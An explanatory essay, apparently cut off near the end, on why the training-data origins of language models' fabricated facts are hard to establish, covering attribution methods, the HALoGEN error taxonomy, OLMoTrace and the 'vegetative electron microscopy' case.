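# Why the origin of a language model's fabricated facts is hard to explain

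## What a fabricated fact is and what it would mean to find its source

Large language models, the programs behind chat assistants such as Claude and ChatGPT, produce text by continuing it. They produce false statements in the same fluent style as true ones, and researchers call many of these false statements hallucinations. A wrong date in an encyclopaedia usually comes from an editor misreading a book or from an error in the book itself. It is much less clear what it would mean to say where a language model's false statement came from.

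Researchers at Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, published an example on their Transformer Circuits Thread. They gave the model Claude 3.5 Haiku the words "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", and it continued with "Pickleball", followed by an accurate description of pickleball as a mixture of tennis, badminton and table tennis. The researchers treat Michael Batkin as a name the model has no information about.

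To produce "Pickleball", the model splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and computes a probability for every token that might come next. The software picks one of the likely tokens, appends it to the text, and repeats the process. The probabilities depend on the model's parameters, a very large set of numbers adjusted during training. In pretraining, the developer runs the model over an enormous quantity of text and adjusts the parameters slightly, passage by passage, to make the actual next token a little more probable. The finished model consists of those numbers and contains no list of the training documents or record of which document changed which number.

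Sentences that begin like the one about Batkin usually end with the name of a sport. The Anthropic researchers therefore call the completion reasonable, because the model has no other information and in effect has to guess a plausible sport at random.

A model that has only gone through pretraining is a base model. Developers turn it into an assistant through post-training, which includes training it on example conversations and rewarding better answers. Claude 3.5 Haiku has gone through both stages. The researchers got the pickleball completion by leaving out the formatting that marks a conversation between a human and an assistant, which makes the model behave much like a base model. When they asked about Batkin in the conversational format, the same model, with the same parameters, apologised and replied that it could find no definitive record of such a sports figure.

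### What counts as a fabricated fact

A fabricated fact is a specific false claim that a model states as true and that was not in the prompt, the text a user supplies. It is one kind of hallucination. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a set of tests for hallucination, gives an example in which a user asks about a Hong Kong bookstore named Storyhouse. No such shop exists, but the model describes its unique collection of novels.

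Other errors can look just like this, including errors about text in the prompt. In another *HalluLens* example, the prompt contains a document that places the 2024 Summer Olympics on Mars. The user asks where they took place according to the document, and the model answers Paris. The Games did take place in Paris, but the answer is wrong because the question was about the document. The text the model got wrong is in the prompt, so nobody has to search the training data for it.

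An outdated fact differs from a fabricated one because the model's training text supports it. A model whose training text ends in September 2023 may answer that the latest Summer Olympics were the Tokyo games of 2021. That answer became false after the Paris games of 2024, but Bang and colleagues do not count it as a hallucination.

A false claim copied from a false source is the hardest kind to tell apart from a fabricated one. *Hallucination to Truth* (2025), a review of research on fact-checking, points out that training text contains mistakes and fiction, and that models learn from both without any explicit mechanism for telling them from the truth. If a hundred web pages wrongly stated that some Michael Batkin plays pickleball, a model that repeated the claim would be copying accurately. Such a claim has a matching source, meaning a training document that states it in the same or other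 words. The output alone doesn't show whether a falsehood was copied or invented. The label "fabricated" is therefore provisional when it is based only on the claim and the prompt, because a search of the training data may turn up a matching source.

Definitions in the literature differ mostly in the standard a claim has to fail. Bang and colleagues compare a model's output with its training data and prompt, and treat its truth about the world separately. *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025), a survey, defines factual fabrication as output that nobody can verify against real-world information. *The Map of Misbelief* (2025) objects that a common division of hallucinations into failures of faithfulness and failures of factuality confuses the source of an error with the criterion for calling it an error. That objection seems right, and it is a good reason to leave the source out of the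 definition of a fabricated fact. Otherwise, we would have to know where a claim came from before we could classify it as fabricated and look for its source.

The pickleball claim is an awkward example of a fabricated fact on a strict reading, because nobody has shown that it is false. There may be a real Michael Batkin who plays pickleball. If there is, the claim is true of him, but the computation that produced it is the same. An account of how the model arrived at "Pickleball" would therefore explain a lucky guess just as well as a false one. For claims of this sort, we need to explain why the model gave a definite answer with so little to go on, rather than where the falsehood entered.

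### Three questions in one

Asking where a fabricated fact came from combines three questions: which training documents contributed to the claim, which computation inside the model produced the words, and why training resulted in a model that answered when it could have declined.

Candidate source documents for the pickleball claim might include news about the sport, profiles of athletes, and pages about other people named Batkin. Two kinds of tools can help find such documents. Text search looks for training documents that share words with the claim. Training data attribution covers any method that scores training examples by how much they contributed to a model's output.

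The question about computation is how the finished model got from the token "of" to the token "Pickleball". Researchers can study this with circuit tracing, without looking at the training data. They break the model's internal activity into features, which are patterns they can link to a concept such as a sport or a known person's name. They then draw an attribution graph, a diagram showing which features influenced other features and the output on one prompt. To check the diagram, they use steering, which means raising or lowering a feature's activity to see how the output changes.

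To explain why a model answered instead of declining, one has to look at its training again, but more at the incentives than at the documents. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) says that a model must always guess the next word during training, so the difficulty is getting it not to hallucinate. In pretraining, a model is not rewarded for leaving a blank. Post-training can teach it to decline, as the apology about Batkin shows, but can also reward it for answering when uncertain. *PhantomBench* (2026), a test built on invented concepts, cites research that links hallucination to such training, and other research which finds that models fabricate more about concepts that are rarer in pretraining data. Researchers can study this question with statistical theory, which works out what errors to expect from a given objective and given data, and with experiments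 that change the training and measure the difference.

Answering one of these questions can leave the others unanswered. If someone proved that news articles about pickleball had made "Pickleball" more probable than "Tennis", that would explain the choice of sport, but not why the model named any sport for a man it had no information about. A theory that predicts guesses about rare names would explain why the model guessed, but it gives no reason for pickleball in particular.

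Published classifications of the tools cover part of this subject. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*, sort methods by whether they score the input, the training data or the model's internal components. They argue that the methods differ less than their separate research communities suppose, because most remove or alter something, or estimate the effect of doing so. Pang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Sourcing*, also separate training data from model structure, and add two tasks: identifying which model wrote a text, and linking an output to outside material. Neither classification includes the training objective, although it is a large part of why the model guessed.

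Users seldom have access to the training data or the model's internal activity, so they tend to ask the model where a claim came from. The model generates its answer the same way it generated the claim, and the answer needs independent checking before it counts as evidence about the training data or the internal activity.

### Causing a claim and supporting it

The word "attribution" also causes confusion. Worledge, Shen and colleagues (2023) observed in *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* that two research communities were using it for separate techniques. Corroborative attribution identifies documents that support an output, whether or not they caused it, while contributive attribution identifies the data that caused the output.

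The ambiguity persists in *HART* (Liang, 2026), which presents a system for "hallucination attribution". The system assigns a false passage a type and an error mechanism, and retrieves related evidence from a collection built from Wikipedia and official websites. This is a sensible way to correct the passage. But the evidence may not have been in the model's training data, so retrieving it does not show where the error came from, even though Liang describes the process as causal tracing.

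Worledge and colleagues define the distinction precisely. A corroborative test takes a claim and a document and returns 1 if the document corroborates the claim and 0 if it does not. "Corroborates" can mean that the document contains the claim word for word, contains a valid paraphrase of it, or logically implies it. The test does not involve the model, so the same documents would support the same sentence if a different model had produced it.

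A contributive test does depend on the model. It considers only training documents, and scores each from 0 to 1 for its importance to the output by comparing the model with a version trained without that document. Existing methods mostly compare the two models' loss, which is roughly how improbable the original answer is under each. The loss can change even when the meaning of the answer doesn't, so Worledge and colleagues propose comparing meanings as well. In their example, a model is asked "What is the diameter of the moon?" and answers "3,475 kilometers". If the model trained without a certain document answered "At least 3,000 kilometers", the document contributed. If it answered "3,475,000 meters", the document did not, because the claim is the same in other units.

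It is easy to find a document that supports a model's answer but did not cause it. An astronomy leaflet printed after the model finished training may give the correct diameter and fully support the answer, but it had no part in producing that answer. A leaflet in the training data might also have made no difference, if thousands of other pages gave the same figure and the model would have learned it anyway.

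Training data can cause a claim without supporting it. Suppose the data held a long series of newspaper profiles of pickleball players, none of them named Batkin, and a model trained without the series completed the sentence about Batkin with "tennis" instead of "pickleball". The profiles would then be a cause of the pickleball claim, though no sentence in them would support it. *ContextCite* (2024) describes a similar situation, in which a model misreads a fact in a document in its prompt and produces an inaccurate statement. A corroborative method might return nothing, because nothing in the prompt supports the statement, while a contributive method would point to the passage that the model misread.

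When a fabricated fact has no matching source, a corroborative search of the training data finds nothing. A contributive method still scores every document, so some document always ranks first. That document is only a candidate until someone shows that it made enough of a difference to count as a cause.

The usual standard for finding the source of a model's output is the leave-one-out effect, which is the change in that output if the model were retrained without one training example. *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (Heo, Yun and colleagues, 2026) calls this kind of retraining the conceptual gold standard. The survey *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022) says an advantage of the leave-one-out effect is that even a layperson can understand it.

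Few organisations can afford to train a leading model once, let alone once per document, so researchers estimate the effect of removing a document with influence functions, which are computed from gradients without retraining. Two training runs on identical data can also yield models that answer the same question differently, and this variation can hide the effect of a missing document. According to the same survey, the number of retrained models needed grows with the inverse square of the acceptable error, so halving the error takes about four times as many. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (2025) shows this difficulty in an experiment with a small network and a standard dataset about concrete. The spread of predictions looked much the same whichever example was missing, and the correlation between predicted and measured effects was close to zero. The slight shifts caused by removing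 an example appeared only in averages over a very large number of runs.

These problems are worse for language models. *Generalized Group Data Attribution* (2024) argues that one missing example among billions is unlikely to change a model's parameters or outputs by a statistically significant amount. Duplicates also hide an example's influence. If two newspapers carried the same article, the model can still learn from one copy when the other is removed, so each copy appears to matter very little. Heo and colleagues therefore study the removal of whole groups, and show that adding up the scores of similar examples misjudges their joint effect.

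It is quite possible that no single document has a measurable leave-one-out effect on the pickleball completion, even though removing all writing about pickleball would change it. In that case, the question "which document did this come from?" would have no good answer, although the claim came from the training data in an ordinary sense.

### Why "no matching source" is hard to establish

We can call a claim invented only if we are confident that no document in the training data states it.

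Most developers keep their training data closed, so outsiders cannot search it. Bang and colleagues, many of whom work at Meta, write that they are "assuming" Wikipedia is in the training data of most advanced models. If researchers have to assume this about Wikipedia, they can know little about whether an obscure sports page was included. Searching the public web is a poor substitute, because a page may have been taken down since training, posted afterwards, or filtered out by the developer.

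Researchers can avoid the problem by inventing the subject. *PhantomBench* asks about concepts constructed so that their non-existence can be verified. *PhantomBench* also finds that models behave on invented concepts much as they do on rare real ones, which suggests that the results carry over to real subjects to some extent. The method does not help someone who has found a strange claim about a real hospital or person. Its guarantee can also fail, because published test questions may end up in the training data of later models. Bang and colleagues generate new questions for each evaluation to reduce that risk.

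Even a search of the complete training text can miss the source of a fabricated fact. A search for the words "Michael Batkin plays pickleball" will not find a sentence such as "Batkin, who first picked up a paddle at sixty, won the doubles". Looser tests for paraphrase and implication find more, but a person or another model then has to judge each candidate, and will sometimes judge wrongly. The source may also be in another language, which an English search would miss. Anthropic found that Claude uses some of the same internal features for the same concepts in English, French and Chinese, and suggests that a model can learn something in one language and use it in another.

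Post-training adds text that a search of web pages would not find, some of it written by the model itself. *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training* (Atmakuru and Goyal, 2026) studies reinforcement learning, a form of post-training in which a model writes out its reasoning and then an answer, and training makes highly rewarded outputs more probable. The reward usually depends only on the final answer. So if the model writes in its reasoning that Mount Everest is in Arizona, then retracts this and answers correctly, training will reinforce the whole text, including the false claim.

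To measure the effect, Atmakuru and Goyal trained six openly available models on factual questions. They collected false statements from the models' reasoning, turned each into a multiple-choice question, and checked how often later versions of the model picked the falsehood. That rate rose by 4.83 percentage points on average for false statements that had led up to a correct and rewarded answer, compared with 0.17 points for false statements about questions kept out of training. Retraction made almost no difference. On the dataset where they could test it, the increases for retracted and unretracted falsehoods differed by at most 0.18 points. The models also became less likely to abstain when asked about the rewarded falsehoods, by 7.23% on average.

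These effects are modest, and Atmakuru and Goyal warn that picking a falsehood from a list is different from producing it unprompted. As a second check, they found that the probability of the models generating the false statements rose sharply after the relevant training step. The mechanism can't explain how a falsehood first appears, because a model has to produce it once before training can reinforce it. But the finding widens the search for a falsehood's source, because a false claim can be in the text that trained a model even if no human ever wrote it down. That text can be searched only if the developer kept the transcripts of the reinforcement learning.

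## How often no source exists: sorting errors by what the training data contained

Most earlier researchers used a search engine or Wikipedia to trace a model's claims to documents. In *HALoGEN*, Ravichander, Ghela and colleagues (2025) gathered false claims from many models, searched large pretraining collections for traces of some of them, and sorted the claims into three types.

An error is Type A if the correct fact was in the pretraining data and the model still got it wrong. It is Type B if an incorrect fact was in the data, or if the model took a fact out of context. It is Type C if the data contained neither a correct nor an incorrect fact, and the model over-generalised. Ravichander and colleagues also describe the types as incorrect recollection, incorrect knowledge in the training data, and fabrication. These descriptions go further than the definitions, which concern only what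 was in the data. "Incorrect recollection" is a diagnosis of what went wrong inside the model, which nobody can make by searching text.

The types can also overlap. If the training data contains both accurate news articles reporting that Barack Obama was born in Hawaii and conspiracy websites claiming he was born in Kenya, a model that answers "Kenya" makes a Type A and a Type B error at once. When no document states the false claim, the error is Type C if the correct fact is also missing, but Type A if the correct fact is present. Counting only Type C errors therefore underestimates how often models make false claims that appear in no training document.

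### Collecting the false claims

The researchers wrote or collected 10,923 prompts in nine domains and gave them to 14 models, including OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, several of Meta's Llama models, and the open model OLMo. This produced about 150,000 responses. The models are all from 2024 or earlier, so their error rates are weak evidence about current systems.

Some prompts ask for a Python program, a biography, a summary of a news article or a simpler version of a passage. Others ask a yes-or-no question with a justification, or how many items on a list meet some condition. The model should decline the prompts in the remaining three domains, which ask for scientific references supporting a false claim, an account of a meeting between two people whose lives never overlapped, or more items than exist, such as two continents whose names contain the letter "v".

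A long response can mix true and false statements, so software splits it into small claims and checks each one. In a Python program, the claims are the names of the packages it imports, which are libraries of ready-made code. The software looks up each name in the Python Package Index, a public catalogue, and then in Python's own documentation. For references, it looks up each title in Semantic Scholar, an index of academic papers. For summaries, language models split the text into separate facts and judge whether the original article supports each one.

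The checks that rely on language models are sometimes wrong. When Ravichander and colleagues judged 100 claims by hand in each of three domains, they agreed with the software on 91% of claims for summaries, 92% for simplified texts and 83% for impossible meetings. *Why and How LLMs Hallucinate* (2025), a later study of how to trace hallucinations, uses only HALoGEN domains that are checked by programs, to avoid depending on a model's judgement.

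The main measure is the share of claims in a response that fail the check, averaged over the responses in which the model did not decline to answer. GPT-4 scored 4% on package names and 86% on the yes-or-no questions. The second figure reflects how the researchers chose the questions. For example, every number they asked the models to test was prime, and no senator matched any of the descriptions they gave. These percentages measure performance on difficult prompts, so they don't show how often the models make errors in ordinary use.

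### Searching for package names

The tracing work covers a small part of this material. Among the traced models, only OLMo has disclosed training data, a collection named Dolma. Ravichander and colleagues searched two public collections as potential sources, C4 (web text) for the Llama models and OpenWebText for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The table shows how many of each model's distinct invented package names occurred in the collection searched.

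| Model | Collection searched | Known to be the model's own data? | Invented names | Names found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo | Dolma | Yes | 73 | 28 (38%) |
| Llama-2-7B | C4 | No | 53 | 23 (43%) |
| Llama-2-13B | C4 | No | 58 | 26 (45%) |
| Llama-2-70B | C4 | No | 61 | 31 (51%) |
| Llama-3-8B | C4 | No | 30 | 18 (60%) |
| Llama-3-70B | C4 | No | 29 | 21 (72%) |
| GPT-3.5 | OpenWebText | No | 38 | 16 (42%) |
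| GPT-4 | OpenWebText | No | 25 | 13 (52%) |

Ravichander and colleagues treat the names they found in C4 as Type B errors. One example is `rest_framework`, which two of the Llama models imported. The software marked it as a hallucination because the Python Package Index has no package under that name. But `rest_framework` is a real library that web developers import under that name, and the index lists it as `djangorestframework`. The check was wrong, and the models' code might have run.

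The researchers read matching documents for five invented packages per model to see what the matches were. Besides packages that the index lists under another name, they found real packages that had since been deprecated, files that existed only inside somebody's project, functions or classes from other packages, and names from programs in other languages. They also found `my_class` and `your_project_directory`, which look like placeholders that readers of a tutorial are meant to replace. A model could easily have learned such a name from a document. But the document would not contain the claim that a package by that name can be installed, so it is a source only in a loose sense.

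### Senators and impossible meetings

For the other domains, the researchers needed rules for deciding when a whole fact was present. One set of prompts contains questions about whether a US senator ever represented a given state after attending a given college. The right answer is always no. Asked about Kentucky and the University of Pennsylvania, Mixtral, a model from the French company Mistral, answered yes and named John Breckinridge.

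Mixtral's answer illustrates the rule well, although Mixtral was not among the six models whose senator errors the researchers traced. The researchers took the senator's real education from Wikidata, a public database. An error is Type A if the collection includes a Wikipedia article that gives the real college. It is Type B if the senator's name occurs in the same document as the false college and at least some of a sample of ten such documents support the false claim. It is Type C if the name never occurs in a document with either college. The researchers examined 500 errors and found that, for the Llama models, C4 commonly contained the correct college, which makes those errors Type A.

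Shared names make this rule harder to apply. Kentucky has had two senators called John Breckinridge, a grandfather and his grandson, and a search by name would return documents about both. A sample of ten documents can also miss a false statement that appears in a document outside the sample.

The impossible meetings come closest to pure invention. The researchers asked the model Falcon-40B about a meeting between the comedian Joan Rivers and Irene Stefani, an Italian missionary who died in 1930, before Rivers was born. The model generated an account in which the two met in the early 1960s as writers on a television show and later wrote a play together.

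Falcon was not traced in this domain either. Under the rule, the error would be Type B if one document named both women. It would be Type C if no document in the collection gave either woman's birth and death dates alongside her name. If the collection had both women's dates, the error would be Type A, because a reader could work out from them that the meeting was impossible. So even a story the model made up entirely can be a Type A error.

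Ravichander and colleagues sampled 100 invented meetings from each of three models: OLMo, Llama-2-13B and Llama-3-8B. The names of the two people said to have met rarely occurred in the same document. This is better evidence for a missing source than the package results, because the test for Type B is so generous that even a list of famous people containing both names would pass. The result is most certain for OLMo, since nobody outside Meta can search the actual training data of the two Llama models.

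Errors in summaries have less to do with training data. Of 100 false statements in summaries by the better models, 83 misrepresented the article in the prompt and 17 added something from outside it. OLMo had produced 11 of those 17, so the researchers examined 50 more of its errors and found that 46% added outside information. For each added fact that was specific enough to trace, they checked ten relevant pretraining documents, and they found no evidence for any of these facts. For simplified texts, they reported that 65.3% of the invented terms they could check occurred in pretraining data. The two results are compatible because a term can occur in thousands of documents that don't support the sentence in which a model used it.

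### Facts in pieces and facts in other words

Suppose one web page reports that M. Batkin won a doubles final, and another lists that final as a pickleball match. Together the pages imply that Batkin plays pickleball, though neither states it. A search for documents containing both "Batkin" and "pickleball" would find nothing, so the claim would look invented.

The HALoGEN rules are inconsistent about facts scattered across documents. In the meetings domain, the correct fact can come from two documents, each giving one person's dates, but the false one must come from a single document containing both names. More generally, Ravichander and colleagues searched for facts as the models had stated them, and they acknowledge that the same facts could be present implicitly.

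Paraphrase makes exact-text search less reliable in some domains than in others. A package name has no synonyms, so searching for its exact characters works reasonably well, but a search for "University of Pennsylvania" can miss a page about a senator that says only "Penn".

Even when a search finds a correct statement, it may be in a form the model can't use. Ai2, which develops OLMo, describes research in which models were more likely to accept a sentence as true when it began with a very common name and ended with a rarer one than when an equivalent sentence reversed the order. The gap largely disappeared when both names were common. Because OLMo's data is public, the researchers could link this pattern to frequency counts from the data. A Type A label may therefore cover both facts the model learned well and facts it learned in only one direction.

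### Do rare word sequences predict errors?

In *Measuring the Impact of Lexical Training Data Coverage on Hallucination Detection*, Zhang, Gotti and colleagues (2025) count how often the word sequences in a question and its answer occur in the training data, which avoids having to decide whether a document states a fact. They then test whether low counts predict a false answer. *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025) gives a theoretical reason to expect some connection, citing a proof that well-calibrated models must hallucinate at a rate at least equal to the share of facts that appear only once in training.

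They used two RedPajama-INCITE models, with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters, whose training data is public. They indexed 1.3 trillion tokens of it, leaving out books for copyright reasons, so that a program could quickly count any exact sequence. For each question, they averaged the counts of sequences of one to five tokens. For the shorter answers, they counted sequences of one or two tokens and the whole answer.

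The questions came from three standard test sets. TriviaQA and NQ-Open consist of factual questions with no supporting text, while CoQA includes a passage that contains the answer. In the main results, an answer counts as hallucinated if it doesn't exactly match a reference answer. This label is crude because it also applies to correct answers that are worded differently.

Zhang and colleagues measured how well the counts separated correct answers from false ones using AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer scores higher than a randomly chosen false one. A value of 0.5 is chance. Counts from the question reached about 0.6 on TriviaQA and NQ-Open and showed no measurable relationship on CoQA. The model's own probability for its answer was a better predictor on all three datasets. Very common answers were often false, which the researchers attribute to memorised or templated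 text. The one strong relationship on CoQA was that answers that occurred more often in the training data were more likely to be right, although this weakened under a looser definition of a correct answer.

On TriviaQA, the average score of three-token sequences differed significantly between questions the model answered correctly and those it got wrong (p = 2.7 × 10⁻⁵). But the two distributions overlapped substantially, and Zhang and colleagues point out that with so many questions even a small difference is statistically significant.

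They then trained simple classifiers to detect false answers and tested them on sets in which half the answers were false. Some classifiers used only the answer's probability, while others also used the question's probability and the counts. The added information raised a small decision tree's accuracy from 77.3% to 78.1% on TriviaQA, from 71.2% to 72.8% on CoQA, and from 58.8% to 72.7% on NQ-Open.

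The NQ-Open gain is less impressive than it looks. Accuracy varied by several percentage points between runs, and it fell to 55.2% when the researchers replaced the raw counts with a score based on how often each token follows the ones before it. In that version, the added features helped the tree isolate 57 false answers, but the examples from this group contain only "Q:", copied from the prompt's format. Catching such answers is useful, but they aren't fabricated facts. Zhang and colleagues call occurrence counts noisy and weak predictors when used alone, and say their results are correlational.

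Their data also shows that a failed text search proves little. In NQ-Open, 21.1% of the four-token sequences and 44.4% of the five-token sequences in the questions did not occur in the 1.3 trillion tokens. Many were ordinary, such as "asked king to send him". If so many short phrases from normal questions are missing, the absence of a whole sentence is weak evidence that its content is missing too.

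### The share without a source

The best available figure is for package names that OLMo invented, because the researchers could search the model's own pretraining data. They did not find 45 of the 73 names, or 62%. With so few names, sampling error alone is about 11 percentage points either way. The unmatched share ranges from 28% to 62% across all eight models, but for the other seven, the researchers searched collections that may not have been the models' training data.

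The 62% is probably too low if a source has to state the false claim, because many of the 28 names that did turn up may have been placeholders or parts of somebody's own project. Real libraries under another name should not be counted. On the other hand, some of the missing names might be in OLMo's post-training text, which Ravichander and colleagues did not search.

The share of errors with no source appears to be much higher for invented meetings, since the two names so rarely occur together. For senators, the correct college was often in the data, but this doesn't show whether the false one was there too. Nobody can average these results into a rate for false claims in general, because the researchers used a different test in each domain and chose prompts that tend to produce errors. There is much less doubt that some errors have no source, since *Why Language Models Hallucinate* shows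 that the training objectives would lead to errors even if the training data contained none.

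## Searching the training text: OLMoTrace and "vegetative electron microscopy"

Ravichander and colleagues began with claims they already knew to be false and looked for each one. OLMoTrace, a tool that Ai2 released in April 2025, starts from a model's whole response, so a user doesn't have to know which claims are suspect. It highlights long or unusual phrases that occur word for word in the model's training data and shows the documents that contain them.

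For OLMo-2-32B-Instruct, OLMoTrace (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) searches everything Ai2 trained the model on. This collection contains 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens, including 1.7 million post-training documents.

### How the search works

Starting from each position in the response, OLMoTrace has to find the longest run of tokens that also occurs in the training data. Reading 4.6 trillion tokens for each response would take too long, so Ai2 sorts the text in advance with infini-gram, a search engine for very large text collections.

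Infini-gram sorts a text's suffixes. A suffix is everything from some position to the end, so "the cat sat" has the suffixes "the cat sat", "cat sat" and "sat". Because the suffixes are in order, the software can find a phrase in about 40 steps, much as a person looks up a word in a dictionary. At each step, it checks the middle of the remaining entries and keeps the half where the phrase belongs.

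Suppose a response contains "plays pickleball in Leeds with his brother", but no training document does. The lookup ends where that phrase would have been in the sorted list of suffixes. The suffix that shares the longest beginning with the phrase must be next to that point. If that suffix begins "plays pickleball in Leeds every Sunday", the longest match starting at "plays" is "plays pickleball in Leeds". The software therefore needs only one lookup for each position in the response, and it can run the lookups in parallel.

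A match can't continue past a full stop or a line break, and it can't begin or end inside a word. The software also drops any match that lies within a longer one.

Many of the remaining matches are stock phrases. To find the unusual ones, the software multiplies together the frequencies of each phrase's tokens in the training data. The product gets smaller as a phrase gets longer or its words get rarer. The software keeps the phrases with the smallest products, about one for every 20 tokens of the response. Liu and colleagues had first kept the longest phrases. When they switched to the smallest products, the share of first-listed documents that were relevant rose from 57.1% to 64.3%.

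For each phrase, the software retrieves up to ten documents, chosen at random if there are more. It merges overlapping phrases into a single highlight, then sorts the documents with BM25, a standard formula that ranks documents by the words they share with a query, giving rare words more weight. The query is the user's prompt plus the whole response. BM25 ranks the retrieved documents only against one another, so even the top document may have little to do with the question.

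Liu and colleagues timed the search on 98 conversations from Ai2's use of its models. The responses averaged 458 tokens, and finding the phrases and retrieving the documents took 4.46 seconds on average.

### What the relevance scores measure

The researchers used the same 98 conversations to rate the documents' relevance from 0 to 3. For an early version of the tool, a human expert gave the first document an average of 1.90 and the top five 1.43. OpenAI's GPT-4o rated the same results somewhat lower, and its ratings correlated with the expert's at 0.73. The researchers then used GPT-4o to tune the settings. For the final version, GPT-4o gave the first document an average of 1.82 and the top five 1.50. It rated 63.3% of the first documents 2 or 3, which Liu and colleagues count as relevant.

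These scores measure whether a document is on the right topic. In the instructions to the human expert, a page about a side effect of breast cancer treatment gets a 2 when the user asked about breast cancer symptoms. A page that contradicts the model's answer could get a 3, so the scores don't show how often the documents support what the model wrote. More than a third of the first documents scored 0 or 1. A 0 means the document is on a different topic, and a 1 means it is on a broader topic or is potentially relevant but gives too little information.

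At launch, the tool covered two sizes of OLMo 2 and a smaller model named OLMoE. In November 2025, Ai2 connected it to the Olmo 3 models, including one that writes out its reasoning before answering. Olmo 3 is the newest family known to work with the tool, and it is unclear whether Ai2 still supports the older models in 2026. Any developer could offer the same search for its own models, but only if it has the complete training data.

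### A false sentence made of real phrases

In this invented example, a user asks an OLMo model for a biography of Michael Batkin, and the response includes this false sentence: "Michael Batkin was born in Leeds and won the men's doubles title at the national championships in 1987." No training document states it, but four phrases from it match text in training documents and pass the filter.

| Phrase in the response | Document that contains it |
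|---|---|
| "Michael Batkin was born in Leeds" | A parish history, about a weaver who died in 1902 |
| "was born in Leeds and won the" | A concert programme, about a pianist |
| "won the men's doubles title at the national" | A newspaper report on two badminton players |
| "at the national championships in 1987" | An obituary of a gymnast |

Each phrase overlaps the next, so the tool merges them and highlights the entire sentence. Ai2's *Going beyond open data*, the post that introduced the tool, mentions that highlighted text may not appear in full in any single document. The parish history would probably come first in the list, because it is the only one of the four documents that contains "Batkin", a rare word that appears in the prompt. A highlight takes the colour of its most relevant document, so the false sentence might appear in the strongest colour.

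A user who only glanced at the screen could conclude that the training data contains the sentence, or even that the sentence is true. Reading the four documents would correct both mistakes. The user might then conclude that the model confused the weaver with a sportsman, which is possible, but the search can't confirm it or rule it out. The model might have produced "Leeds" as a plausible English birthplace even if Ai2 had never included the parish history.

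In *Olmo 3 is a fully open LLM*, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) describes asking the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3-Think model for a conference biography of himself. The model falsely wrote that he had co-founded a company named co:here and worked at Anthropic. Willison found that none of the documents highlighted in the OLMoTrace panel had anything to do with him. One matched the phrase "is a software engineer and entrepreneur based in" but was about someone else, and another matched a phrase about the societal implications of technology.

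His result doesn't prove that the two false jobs had no source. A web page might have attributed one of them to him in different wording, or in a phrase too short to pass the filter.

### Matches are neither causes nor support

Liu and colleagues warn users not to treat the retrieved documents as causes of the output, or as supporting evidence or citations for it. OLMoTrace therefore provides neither contributive nor corroborative attribution, although users can sometimes find corroboration by reading the documents. Liu and colleagues also justify the method with the heuristic that training text resembling an output is likely to have influenced it, but they didn't test this.

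Ai2 is less careful in its publicity. In a December 2025 newsletter, it describes the tool as tracing outputs "back to their source" (Ai2, 2025). In the Olmo 3 announcement, which Willison quotes, it promises that users can see why a model does something as well as what it does.

The paper's abstract lists hallucination among three subjects that the tool can help people explore, but none of the three case studies is about a hallucination. In the first, on fact checking, the model wrote that the Space Needle was built for the 1962 World's Fair, and the user can open web pages containing those words and judge whether the pages are reliable. In the second, a Tolkien-style story includes "I'm going on an adventure", which also occurs in a piece of hobbit fan fiction. The third is about a step in a mathematics problem, a calculation that equals 210 and appears word for word in the post-training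 data. Ai2 remarks that the model could easily have memorised it. But a model that had learned to do the calculation would write the same line, so the match doesn't show whether the model memorised the line or worked it out.

The launch post does include a false statement, the 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model's claim that its knowledge ended in August 2023. Its pretraining data ended in December 2022. OLMoTrace found post-training examples containing the later date, and Ai2 removed such dates from the data for the 32-billion-parameter model. This use of the tool is convincing because the matching text contains the false date itself and Ai2 could act on the finding. However, Ai2 writes only that the model "may have learned" the date there, and doesn't report testing this by retraining the 13B model without those examples. If the explanation is right, the model copied the date from those examples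 and didn't fabricate it.

Exact matching also works badly when a model changes a few words of its source. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports preliminary tests on code with renamed variables and functions. Each new name breaks the longest match in two. OLMoTrace did better than a rival method on passages of 7 tokens, which seldom contained a renamed item. On passages longer than 15 tokens, it fell behind by 29.7 to 45.3 points on a measure of how high the true source ranks in the results. The short fragments that still matched also occurred in many other programs. A false biography that copies one person's life story but changes the name, town and dates would probably cause the same problem.

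Even numerous matches may not be in the part of the response that needs explaining. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) applied the OLMoTrace settings to moral judgements by OLMo-2-32B. About 86% of the matching tokens were in the model's written-out reasoning, 12% in its explanation, and only about 1% in the decision. Some of this difference is expected, because a decision is usually shorter than the reasoning for it.

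### Tracing "vegetative electron microscopy"

Investigators had more success with "vegetative electron microscopy", a nonsense term found in scientific papers. Scanning electron microscopes are common laboratory instruments, but there is no such thing as a vegetative electron microscope. In November 2022, a Russian chemist writing under a pseudonym pointed out the phrase on PubPeer, a website for discussing published research. The chemist also told Alexander Magazinov, a software engineer who looks for scientific fraud. Magazinov soon found the phrase in several other papers.

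Retraction Watch's *As a nonsense phrase of shady provenance makes the rounds* reproduces a page from a 1959 article printed in two columns. "Vegetative" ends a line in the left column, directly opposite "electron microscopy" in the right. Software that read a scan of the page straight across would join them. Magazinov speculated that an AI model had picked up the phrase from such a scan, and that a network of fraudulent authors had then copied the model's text from paper to paper.

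Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masri (2025), in *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers*, found that the scanning error affected two articles from the 1950s in the journal *Bacteriological Reviews*. They also found a second possible origin. Two Iranian papers from 2017 and 2019 used the phrase in English captions and abstracts, and the Farsi words for "vegetative" and "scanning" differ by a single dot. Retraction Watch reports that the publisher MDPI corrected "vegetative electron microscopy" to "scanning electron microscopy" in another paper, which fits this explanation.

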